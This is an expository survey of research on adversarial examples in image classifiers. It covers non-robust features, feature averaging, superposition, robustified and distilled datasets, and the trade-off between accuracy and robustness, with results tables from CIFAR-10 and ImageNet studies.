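Networks could differ in this way if each picked up different fragments of the same object. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger patterns that people recognise. For example, the texture of a dog's nose predicts "dog" but is easy to overwrite, unlike the shape of the whole dog. They described such features as entangled with robust ones and distinguished them from dataset artefacts unrelated to the visible object.

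To test for entanglement, they trained classifiers on random-target and shifted-target sets and tested them on robustified test images, which should carry only robust features. If the brittle features were separate artefacts, they would not help on these images. A random-target classifier should then do no better than chance, apart from leakage, and a shifted-target classifier should do worse than chance.

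On CIFAR-10, the random-target classifier scored 21% to 23% on images rebuilt from adversarially trained networks, compared with 10% for guessing. The shifted-target classifier scored 11% to 14%. This is only slightly better than guessing, but robust features lowered the score, so entangled features must have slightly more than offset their effect. On nine groups of ImageNet classes, the shifted-target classifier scored 22% to 24%, which is harder to interpret because dogs dominate those groups. The rebuilt images may also contain some brittle patterns, because adversarially trained networks still use some of them.

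To study which features networks have in common, Springer and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier on images rebuilt from other networks. It correctly classified 58.3% of the images rebuilt from another ordinary network and 79.9% of those rebuilt from a network adversarially trained with a tiny ℓ2 budget of 1/16. With a budget of 1, the figure fell to 56.3%.

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon repeated the comparison on ImageNet with twelve other networks. They altered a photograph by up to 16/255 until a ResNet-50's last layer responded to it the same way as to a chosen target photograph. Then they measured the cosine similarity between a different network's last-layer values for the two photographs (1 means the same direction).

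| Network under test | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 1 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| EfficientNetB4 (convolutional) | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT (transformer) | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP (transformer, trained on captions) | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

The columns show how robust the ResNet-50 was. The rise along each row is more informative than the level, since the baseline similarity between any two images differs from network to network. For all twelve networks, similarity was highest at a small or moderate budget. Ordinary networks seem to share few features with each other, while a slightly robust network shares features with all of them.

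CLIP is the most relevant model here because it was trained to match pictures with captions rather than to assign ImageNet classes. Attacks meant to produce a chosen class fooled it 0.4% of the time when made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 26.7% when made on one trained with a budget of 1. The barrier that Li and colleagues found between paradigms may therefore apply mainly to the most brittle features, which differ even between ordinary networks trained on the same objective.

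### What gradient descent makes of robust features

Two theoretical studies give a possible reason why a network would learn fragments when whole patterns are available, which entanglement does not explain. Both use artificial data on which a robust and accurate network provably exists, but ordinary gradient descent provably finds a non-robust one.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) considered k clusters of images, where each image has d values. The cluster centres μⱼ have length √d and are at right angles to each other, and each image is a centre plus random noise. Some clusters form class +1 and the others class −1, as several breeds might make up "dog" and several others "cat". A robust network can have a separate neuron for each cluster. Any two centres are √(2d) apart, so an attacker has to move an image roughly half that distance, √(d/2), to reach the other class.

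Gradient descent instead aligns every neuron of a class with the sum of that class's centres. The network then classifies an image x by the sign of ⟨v, x⟩, where v is the sum of the centres in class +1 minus the sum of those in class −1. This classifier's weakness follows in three steps.

1. At a centre of class +1, the score ⟨v, x⟩ is d, because only that one centre contributes.
2. The vector v combines k perpendicular vectors of length √d, so its length is √(kd).
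3. Moving the image a distance δ against v lowers the score by δ√(kd). The score reaches zero at δ = d/√(kd) = √(d/k).

In the experiment, where d = 3,072 and k = 10, the averaging network fails when an input is moved a distance of about 17.5, and the robust network fails at about 39. The gap widens as the number of clusters grows. The averaged direction is a useful non-robust feature of the data because it predicts the label but a small change to the input reverses the prediction, even though every cluster centre in the average is robust.

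More detailed labels solve the problem in this model. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that if the training labels identify each example's cluster, gradient descent learns one cluster per neuron, and a two-class decision derived from that network is as robust as possible up to a constant factor. They also divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and found that a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels distinguished the groups more robustly than one trained on the two group labels. However, networks ordinarily trained on CIFAR-10 already use all ten labels, and their accuracy still falls to zero under adversarial perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 0.5. This suggests either that class labels are still too coarse or that averaging is only part of the cause.

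The theorem requires the number of input values to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that would be ten billion values if the constant were 1. The experiment still showed averaging with only 3,072 values, and raising the number of training examples from 1,000 to 50,000 did not prevent it. Larger learning rates or starting weights weakened the averaging, so the result does not cover every way of running gradient descent.

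Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, used data somewhat closer to photographs. Each image is a sum of about k patterns from a dictionary of d, plus noise, and every pattern has a similar influence on the label. In their model, standard training produces neurons whose weights are approximately

w ≈ Mⱼ + c·Σᵢ wᵢ*Mᵢ, with c of order k/d.

Mⱼ is one clean pattern from the dictionary. The sum, called a dense mixture, adds a small amount of every other pattern, each with the sign wᵢ* of its influence on the label. An ordinary image contains only a few patterns, so it hardly activates the mixture. An attacker can add a little of every pattern at once. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this change activates the mixture about √d times as strongly as an ordinary image of the same ℓ2 size. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

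Gradient descent builds up the mixture because each step moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average, and the signed sum of all the patterns always has this correlation. This happens even though the sum would be a poor classifier by itself when the images are noisy. The mixture appears even if training starts from the clean patterns. Overfitting does not cause it, since the result holds with unlimited training data and a penalty on large weights. The mixture also hardly depends on the random starting weights, so the same perturbation fools independently trained networks.

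Allen-Zhu and Li attribute non-robust features to the data and the type of model as well as to gradient descent. They point out that standard training finds the most robust classifier directly on other data, such as well-behaved Gaussian clusters with a linear rule for the labels. On their sparse data, a linear classifier cannot be robust however it is trained, because it cannot cut off faint signals as a network with thresholds can.

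### Too many features in too few dimensions

A dense mixture puts traces of many patterns into one neuron. Superposition has a similar effect, but it happens because the layer has too few dimensions for its features. A layer with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other. Networks can store more than n features if few are active at once, but the directions then overlap. When feature i is active with strength aᵢ, it also adds aᵢ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ to the reading of feature j, where fᵢ and fⱼ are their directions. On ordinary inputs this interference is small, and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses it.

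An attacker can make the small effects add up by changing many features at once. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.2 with each of 100 others, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Using the whole budget on one of the others moves the target feature by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Spreading it evenly changes each of the 100 by 0.05 and moves the target by 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, ten times as much. In a deep network, the attacker can repeat this at every layer.

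In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition causes vulnerability in small networks. The networks were trained to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each feature is active less often. Across 30 networks, those with more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs, which interfere little.

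They also tested the reverse, whether adversarial training reduces superposition. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, and in one pair of networks, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Some robust networks resisted attack better than their remaining superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

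For real networks the evidence is indirect, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to the layers of ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild a layer's values from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The autoencoders were more accurate on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. But values that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild, whether or not the features interfere. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 351 dictionary features on average, compared with 126 for ordinary images, as one would expect from superposition, but examples from the one-step attack activated only 128.

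In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connected this account to non-robust features. Elimadi used the same small networks but with 30 robust features, multiplied by 6, and 70 non-robust ones, multiplied by 0.2. At each of four levels of sparsity, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, standard training dropped none. On this evidence, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features to store.

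The result was clean largely because of the experiment's design. The attack budget was a tenth of the average size of an input, or roughly 1 or slightly more, while a planted non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker could overwrite any of these features several times over. The task was also reconstruction, so the features had no labels to predict, and "non-robust" meant faint. Elimadi acknowledges that this only approximates the original definition.

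### What the accounts predict for mislabelled adversarial examples

Any explanation of brittleness has to fit the shifted-target result. The table sets out what each account implies.

| Account | What the perturbation contains | Expected result of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Brittle patterns in the data | Patterns that go with the target class | Works for any network that can detect them |
| Shortcuts of one paradigm | Patterns favoured by the attacked network's paradigm | Works within that paradigm, poorly elsewhere |
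| Entanglement | Fragments of the target's visible patterns | Works, and helps on robustified test images too |
| Averaging or dense mixtures | A blend of all the patterns of the target class | Works for networks that blend in the same way |
| Superposition | Many features that overlap with the target's | Works if networks overlap features in similar ways |

The main result is compatible with all five, so it is not evidence for one over another. For feature averaging, the prediction can be checked by hand. Suppose every image in the cluster model gets the opposite label and a perturbation of size δ towards that label. The original content now links the averaged direction v to the wrong class with average strength √(d/k), and the perturbation links it to the right class with strength δ. The perturbation's link is stronger once δ exceeds √(d/k), which is exactly the size needed to fool the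 first network. A second network that also averages should therefore learn the right direction from wrongly labelled images. Allen-Zhu and Li make the related conjecture that the relabelled sets of Ilyas and colleagues amount to adding dense mixtures to the training data.

This is harder to explain by superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful circuits. But if an attack makes a network classify an image as a cat by slightly activating a hundred unrelated features, those features are not correlated with cats in real photographs. A new network would learn nothing useful from them unless its features happened to overlap in the same way. Similar data might produce similar overlaps, but Gorton and Lewis's experiments do not establish this, and without similar overlaps interference would produce only adversarial bugs.

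### Which accounts are rivals?

Superposition conflicts with the account of Ilyas and colleagues only if it is claimed to be the sole cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that it is the primary cause, but Goodfellow and colleagues' attack also fooled a linear classifier, which has no hidden layer in which to superpose features. Goh's sum of faint directions in CIFAR-10 is brittle too, and it involves no network. Superposition is therefore not necessary for adversarial examples, though it may well make deep networks more vulnerable than their features alone would. If superposition describes how networks store brittle features, it is compatible with the original account, and Elimadi combines the two in this way.

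Ilyas and colleagues and Li and colleagues disagree largely because they define "useful" differently. Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern useful if it predicts the label, while Li and colleagues require it to help under several training objectives. A pattern can easily meet the first definition without meeting the second. Entanglement is compatible with both positions, but it somewhat weakens the claim that the patterns are meaningless to people, since a pattern can be a fragment of something they recognize, such as a dog's nose.

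Allen-Zhu and Li disagree more sharply with Elimadi about what adversarial training does to a network's features. Allen-Zhu and Li hold that it cleans the existing features and removes none, whereas Elimadi finds that it removes the non-robust ones. A difference between their models could explain both results. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, every pattern in the dictionary is worth keeping once the mixture is gone. Elimadi planted 70 features that are too faint to survive the attack, and photographs could contain both kinds.

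The gradient-descent results are the most serious challenge to blaming the data. Those artificial datasets do contain non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, but a classifier can be accurate without them. In these cases the way networks learn is at fault, and finer labels or adversarial training can correct it with almost no loss of accuracy. Blaming learning depends on the data allowing a classifier that is both robust and accurate, which the theorems guarantee for clusters and sparse dictionaries but not for photographs.

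## Can non-robust features be removed from a training set?

Standard training on Ilyas and colleagues' robustified dataset gave 48.20% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. This suggested that non-robust features could be filtered out of a dataset once, and that anyone could then train robust models on it with standard methods. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that adversarial training takes more than a day on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning a classifier on a finished robust dataset takes at most ten minutes. Unlike a trained model, a dataset also works with any network design and any software.

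Filtering can remove non-robust features completely in a simple setting. Wu and colleagues analysed data in which one coordinate equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability p, while many other coordinates are only weakly correlated with the label, each with a mean of μ times its value. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size 2μ can reverse the correlation of every weak coordinate but can't change the sign of the strong one. A linear classifier trained on these data relies mostly on the weak coordinates, and its robust accuracy falls below 0.2%. The best filtered dataset replaces every weak coordinate with a constant. A classifier trained on it can only use the strong coordinate, so its accuracy stays at p or above under any perturbation smaller than 1. But this filter requires robust and non-robust features to have separate coordinates, and nobody has found such coordinates for photographs.

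### Later tests of the robustified set

Crawford and colleagues repeated the 2019 experiment on CIFAR-10 with larger budgets. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, rebuilt the training images from its last layer, and trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the standard way. The table shows accuracy on real test images. Where a budget is given, accuracy is measured under a 100-step PGD attack.

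| Training | Standard accuracy | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 78.8% | 61.6% |
| Standard, robustified set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Standard, control set | 81.5% | 3.4% | – | 2.0% |

At a perturbation size of 3/255, the original finding holds, and training on the robustified set gives far higher robust accuracy than training on the control set. At 8/255, both sets give 2.0%. On SVHN, the robustified set's robust accuracy shows a similar decline, from 66.3% at 3/255 to 12.7% at 8/255, while adversarial training gives 63.2% at 8/255.

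These results are consistent with those of Ilyas and colleagues. A budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of about 1.7, more than three times the largest budget they used on CIFAR-10. Their figure had already fallen to 21.85% at 0.5. But Crawford and colleagues' source network could withstand many attacks at 8/255, and the new network gained almost none of that robustness. The true figures are probably lower for every network in the table, because each attack targeted one particular wrong class, which is harder to reach than just any wrong class.

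Other researchers tested the idea with AutoAttack. The table collects results for robustified CIFAR-10 sets made with networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, as in the original experiment. They come from Li and colleagues, from Wu and colleagues, and from Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*

| Tested by | Network | Budget | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
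|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-18 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 81.8% | 19.5% |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-18 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 81.8% | 12.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 77.5% | 36.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.6% | 14.6% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | VGG11 | ℓ2, 0.25 | 68.4% | 26.3% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | VGG11 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 68.4% | 6.9% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | VGG11 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 68.4% | 1.2% |

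The robustified set gives a network some real robustness against small changes, but the amount depends heavily on training settings that hardly affect standard accuracy. Tsilivis and colleagues' conclusion that the robustness claimed in 2019 was an illusion is too strong. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Li and colleagues measured 19.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD. Much of the disagreement seems to come from data augmentation, the randomly flipped and cropped copies that engineers usually add during training. Tsilivis and colleagues left them out. When Li and colleagues did the same, their network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 19.5% to 8.2% at the ℓ2 budget and from 12.4% to 4.3% at the ℓ∞ budget, while its standard accuracy fell by only 4 points.

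The robustness gained from a robustified training set carries over even less to other kinds of training. Li and colleagues also built a robustified set from a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and used it for supervised, contrastive, masked-image and diffusion training. The least robust of the four resulting classifiers classified 0.23% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255.

### Optimising a dataset directly

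Tsilivis and colleagues also tried to create robust data without a robust network to copy. They used kernel regression, which predicts the label of an image x by the formula

f(x) = K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · Y,

where X is the set of training images, Y their labels, and K a measure of similarity between images. With a suitable K, the formula describes what an extremely wide neural network would predict after training. It gives the trained classifier as an explicit function of the training set, so one can calculate how a change to any training pixel would affect the predictions. The method repeats three steps.

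1. Attack a batch of original images with PGD, using the kernel classifier's gradients.
2. Compute the classifier's loss on the attacked images.
3. Adjust the pixels and labels of the training set to lower that loss.

A small convolutional network trained on 40,000 optimised CIFAR-10 images had 72.1% standard accuracy and 67.0% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. With adversarial training, the same design reached only 58.1% and 31.5%. Under AutoAttack, however, the network trained on the optimised images classified no images correctly, while the adversarially trained one still scored 26.2%.

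PGD failed because the network was overconfident, a weakness that Croce and Hein had designed AutoAttack to get round. If z is the list of class scores, p the list of class probabilities and y the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = Σ pⱼ · ∇(zⱼ − z_y), summed over the wrong classes j.

When the network puts almost all its probability on the correct class, every pⱼ in the sum is close to zero, and so is the gradient. AutoAttack's other loss uses differences between scores and has no pⱼ factor.

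Tsilivis and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained the small network on the robustified set released by Ilyas and colleagues. At 8/255, AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack left 60.0% accuracy, the version of PGD with the other loss left 0.0%, and Square Attack left 0.07%. They trained this network for up to 2,000 passes through the data without augmentation, which may have made the overconfidence worse.

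Wu and colleagues had more success with a similar loop built around an ordinary network. They updated the network on the current dataset, attacked the original images, and changed the dataset's pixels to lower the loss on the attacked images. Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 scored 54.7% at 2/255 and 26.8% at 4/255, with standard accuracy above 85%. But they fine-tuned a classifier already trained on ordinary images, so the experiment doesn't show how robust a network trained from scratch on the new dataset would be.

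In one much simpler baseline, they attacked a standard classifier, kept the correct labels on the attacked images, and fine-tuned the classifier on this fixed set. It scored 48.2% at 2/255 and 17.9% at 4/255, higher than with the released robustified set. This is probably because the attack makes brittle patterns point away from the correct label, so the network learns to rely on them less. On this evidence, rebuilding images from a robust network is not the best way to make a fixed dataset that discourages brittle features.

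### Why so little robustness carries over

Li and colleagues infer that robust features are not enough to make a classifier robust. They think some of the vulnerability comes from the model, so engineers have to change how it learns as well as the training data. For example, a network could learn only robust features from the filtered images and still have adversarial bugs.

Crawford and colleagues argue instead that the new network rebuilds non-robust features from the filtered images. Robust and non-robust features are entangled, so an image that shows a dog's outline also shows the texture of its nose and fur. The filter keeps both, and standard training does not favor the outline.

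Their ensemble measure, which compares an attack's effect on one network with its effect on others trained the same way, can help decide between these explanations. If bugs caused the gap, most successful attacks on the new network should leave the other networks' outputs almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, 40.3% of successful attacks did so at 3/255, 30.9% at 5/255 and only 9.6% at 8/255.

At the largest budget, the attack lowers accuracy from 84.5% to 2.0%, and bugs account for about 8 of the roughly 82 points lost. By a rough calculation, removing every bug would therefore raise robust accuracy to about 10% at most, far below the adversarially trained network's 61.6%. At 3/255, where bugs matter more, the same calculation gives at most 59%, compared with 83.2% for adversarial training.

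All the networks in the ensemble learned from rebuilt images, so they could all rely on artefacts of the rebuilding process that don't occur in real photographs, a possibility neither explanation covers. The original experiment gives some reason to suspect this, since its classifier was less robust on ordinary test images than on rebuilt ones.

### The second-order set

Crawford and colleagues offer more direct evidence that non-robust features return. They applied the rebuilding procedure again, this time to the last layer of the network trained on the robustified set.

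If a ship image is changed until its features in an adversarially trained network match those of a dog, it comes to look like a dog, because only visible changes can move that network's features far enough. With a standard network, which was used for the control set, the image still looks like a ship. The images in the second-order set mostly looked like their starting images on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so Crawford and colleagues concluded that the new network relies on incoherent, brittle features much like those of a standard network.

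The pictures show that the network's last layer is easy to manipulate with changes that people barely notice, but we can't tell why by looking at them. Gradient descent follows whatever route lowers the loss fastest, so a network with sound features and many bugs could also produce rebuilt images that still look like ships.

Training another network on the second-order set would be a better test, because that network could learn to recognise real photographs only if the faint changes contained predictive patterns. Crawford and colleagues report no such experiment, so their main evidence is the ensemble measure.

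Under perturbations of up to 3/255, the network trained on the robustified set classified 42.2% of images correctly, compared with 3.7% for the standard network, so filtering had changed what the network learned. Most plausibly, filtering removes the faintest patterns and leaves others that survive slightly larger changes, but not changes of up to 8/255.

This also makes the dispute with Li and colleagues narrower than it looks. A set of images can contain robust features without making a network use them. Li and colleagues' results show that training on such images is not enough to make a network robust, but they do not show that a network relying only on robust features would be vulnerable.

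### Compressing adversarial training into a few images

More recently, researchers have tried to pass on robustness through a much smaller dataset. Dataset distillation replaces a training set with a few synthetic images per class from which a network can still learn. In *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025) use synthetic images to reproduce the course of adversarial training.

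1. Train a network adversarially on the full dataset, with a budget of 4/255, and save its weights along the way.
2. Smooth the sequence by replacing each set of weights θₜ with a running average, θ̄ₜ = α·θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)·θₜ, where α is close to 1.
3. Start a student network from a saved point θ̄ₜ and train it on the synthetic images for a few ordinary steps, giving weights θˢ.
4. Compare θˢ with a later saved point θ̄ₜ₊ₘ, and change the synthetic pixels to lower ‖θˢ − θ̄ₜ₊ₘ‖² / ‖θ̄ₜ₊ₘ − θ̄ₜ‖². Then return to step 3.

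If this works, ordinary training on the synthetic images moves a network's weights in the same direction as adversarial training on the full dataset. With ten images per class on CIFAR-10, matching an unsmoothed adversarial run gave 4.8% robust accuracy, slightly less than the 5.6% from matching a standard run. Smoothing the adversarial run raised robust accuracy to 11.9%. Lai and colleagues found that weights change more abruptly in adversarial training than in standard training, and they think a few images cannot reproduce such abrupt changes.

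In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) define an image's robust margin as the smallest lead the correct class keeps over its closest rival under any allowed change. An image is robustly classified only if this margin is positive. They criticise earlier robust distillation methods for giving every attacked image equal weight, although the images with the smallest margins determine robust accuracy. They also criticise these methods for matching the average features of ordinary and attacked images without pushing neighbouring classes apart. Their own method trains on small-margin images first and adds a loss that separates the classes.

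The table shows both methods on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The two groups ran PGD with their own settings, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Images per class | Lai and colleagues: standard accuracy | PGD | Li, Ma and colleagues: standard accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 14.3% | 35.0% | 14.3% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 11.9% | 48.3% | 6.8% | 2.3% |
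| 50 | 62.9% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

With more images, standard accuracy rises and robust accuracy mostly falls. Lai and colleagues also report 12.2% under AutoAttack, apparently for one image per class. This figure is doubtful because AutoAttack should be stronger than ten steps of PGD, yet their comparison method scored higher under AutoAttack (8.2%) than under PGD (6.5%). Their PGD results are lower still on harder datasets, with 4.0% on CIFAR-100 at 4/255 and 4.2% on Tiny-ImageNet at 2/255, both with 50 images per class.

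The 2026 results support the criticism of earlier work, at least for one method. With 50 images per class, ROME, a 2025 method designed for robustness, did worse under AutoAttack than D4M, an ordinary distillation method, at every perturbation budget from 1/255 to 4/255. But Li, Ma and colleagues' method barely improves on D4M in the same test. It scored 22.5% against 21.8% at 2/255, was almost level at 4/255, and fell behind at 1/255 and 3/255. Their headline average gain of 2.8 points comes from weaker attacks at 2/255.

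Their theoretical argument also has a gap. They show that lowering the worst loss is equivalent to raising the smallest margin, but robust accuracy depends on how many margins are positive. Raising the smallest margin from −5 to −4, for example, leaves that image misclassified and robust accuracy unchanged.

### Can filtering replace adversarial training?

No one can yet remove non-robust features from a training set. Among these attempts on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' has the highest AutoAttack result at a budget of 4/255, 26.8%. By comparison, a small ResNet-20 that Tsilivis and colleagues adversarially trained without augmentation scored 35.4% at 8/255, twice that budget.

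Filtering also does not remove the need for adversarial attacks. The filter of Ilyas and colleagues and the distillation method of Lai and colleagues both require an adversarially trained network. The methods of Tsilivis and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues do not, but they run attacks throughout the construction of the dataset. A shared dataset could still save computation for someone who wants to train many networks and only needs protection against very small changes to the input.

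Better filters may narrow the gap, but closing it is hard because a filtered dataset is fixed before the new network starts training. In adversarial training, by contrast, each new attack targets the features the network is using at that moment. If the network starts to rely on the texture of a dog's nose, the next attack can alter that texture and raise the loss.

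## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

An adversarially trained classifier usually makes more mistakes on unmodified images than a standard one. In Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on these images from 95.25% to 90.83%. This loss is unavoidable only if robust patterns can't supply the information that non-robust ones carry.

A robust classifier could be less accurate because no classifier can be both robust and fully accurate on the distribution of images. The training set could also be too small for a classifier to learn the robust features well. The model class, which is the set of functions a network can represent, might contain no suitable classifier. Or the training method might fail to find a suitable classifier that the data and the network allow. Engineers can collect more images, choose a larger network or change the training,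 but they can't remove a conflict between accuracy and robustness that comes from the distribution itself.

### A distribution where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed such a distribution in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has two kinds of feature.

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
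- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Suppose p = 0.95 and η = 3/√d. With d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, η is about 0.054, and a classifier that used a single weak feature would be right about 52% of the time. The average of all the weak features has the same mean, ηy, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d, a third of η. Zero is therefore three standard deviations from the mean, and a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

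An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift every weak feature by ε against the label. This moves the mean of their average from ηy to (η − ε)y and leaves the spread unchanged. No change smaller than 1 can reverse the sign of the strong feature, as in the data that Wu and colleagues could filter perfectly.

| Attack budget | Accuracy using the weak average | Accuracy using the strong feature |
|---|---|---|
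| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| η/3 | 97.72% | 95% |
| η | 50% | 95% |
| 2η | 0.13% | 95% |

At an attack budget of η/3, the weak average is still the better choice, with or without an attack. Robustness and accuracy conflict at larger budgets. At 2η, an attack can make the weak features of one class look exactly like the unmodified weak features of the other. For d = 3,072, that budget is only about a ninth of a weak feature's ordinary spread.

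Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every classifier, including one that combines the two kinds of feature. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy at a budget of 2η or more is at most δp/(1 − p).

1. On unmodified data, the strong and weak features point to the same class in a share p of examples and to different classes in the remaining 1 − p. Let a be the classifier's error rate when they agree and c its error rate when they conflict. Its standard error is pa + (1 − p)c, which is at most δ.
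2. Now shift every weak feature by 2η against the label. If an example's strong feature is right, the attacked example looks exactly like an unmodified example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked example right only when it would get the unmodified one wrong, so its accuracy on these examples is c.
3. If the strong feature is wrong, the attacked example looks like an unmodified example of the other class on which the features agree. Accuracy on these examples is a.
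4. Robust accuracy under this attack is therefore pc + (1 − p)a. Multiplying the inequality from step 1 by p/(1 − p) gives pc + ap²/(1 − p) ≤ δp/(1 − p). Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, and the bound follows.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature reaches. Classifiers with intermediate standard accuracy can also come close to their limits. For example, one that uses the strong feature on a random fifth of examples and the weak average on the rest has 98.9% standard accuracy and 19.1% robust accuracy. No amount of data or computation changes these limits, because the proof depends only on the data distribution.

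### Non-robust features need not cause a conflict

A robust classifier loses accuracy in this model because the strong feature is wrong on 5% of examples. Only the weak features can correct those mistakes, and an attacker can reverse those features. A classifier that uses the strong feature alone therefore loses at most 1 − p in standard accuracy. If p were 0.999, the strong feature would be right 99.9% of the time with or without an attack, slightly more often than the weak average on unmodified data. The weak features would still be useful and non-robust, but a classifier that ignored them would lose almost no accuracy.

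Ilyas and colleagues describe an example with two features in which robustness doesn't reduce accuracy. Many boundaries separate the two classes perfectly. Training with a standard loss function leads to one that relies partly on a predictive but brittle feature, so the classifier is perfectly accurate but easy to fool. Adversarial training removes the reliance on this feature, and the resulting classifier is perfectly accurate both with and without an attack. They illustrate the example with a diagram and call the proof straightforward. The example shows that finding non-robust features in a dataset, as the retraining experiments do, isn't enough to establish that a robust classifier must be less accurate.

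Human vision shows that fairly good robust classification is possible, but not that it can match the best standard accuracy. People recognise objects well and small perturbations don't fool them, which might suggest that photographs resemble the second example. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than trained networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore.

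### How far apart are images with different labels?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested one way accuracy and robustness could conflict in real images. If an image of a dog and an image of a cat are less than 2ε apart, an attacker who can change each by up to ε could turn both into the same image, and no classifier could label both correctly. This can't happen if all differently labelled images are more than 2ε apart.

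They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the closest training image with a different label, and did the same for test images. The table gives the smallest distances they found, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
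| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The classes are separated on all four datasets once a few bad examples are removed. SVHN contained one image twice with different labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images. The margin is much narrower on SVHN than on the other three datasets. Half the distance between its closest two training images from different classes is 0.047, or 12/255, so a perturbation budget above that would allow both to be changed into the same image.

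Yang and colleagues then proved that if images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate even under attacks smaller than r. This classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance. An unmodified image of a dog is at distance 0 from the dog class and at least 2r from every other class. After an attack smaller than r, it is less than r from the dog class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a dog.

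This classifier is also locally smooth, because moving the input a little changes its distances by at most that amount. Yang and colleagues also built networks that were accurate and robust on some of the datasets, to show that networks can represent such a classifier. They concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The proof constructs its classifier from every image that could belong to each class, whereas an engineer has only a sample. The theorem also holds for any labelling of separated images, including a meaningless one, so it doesn't show that anyone could learn the classifier from examples. The table shows that test images are far from training images of other classes, but it doesn't give their distances to training images of their own class.

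The ℓ∞ norm makes separation especially easy. Two images are at least 0.2 apart if any one of their thousands of colour values differs by 0.2, so most pairs of different photographs would be that far apart, even two of the same dog.

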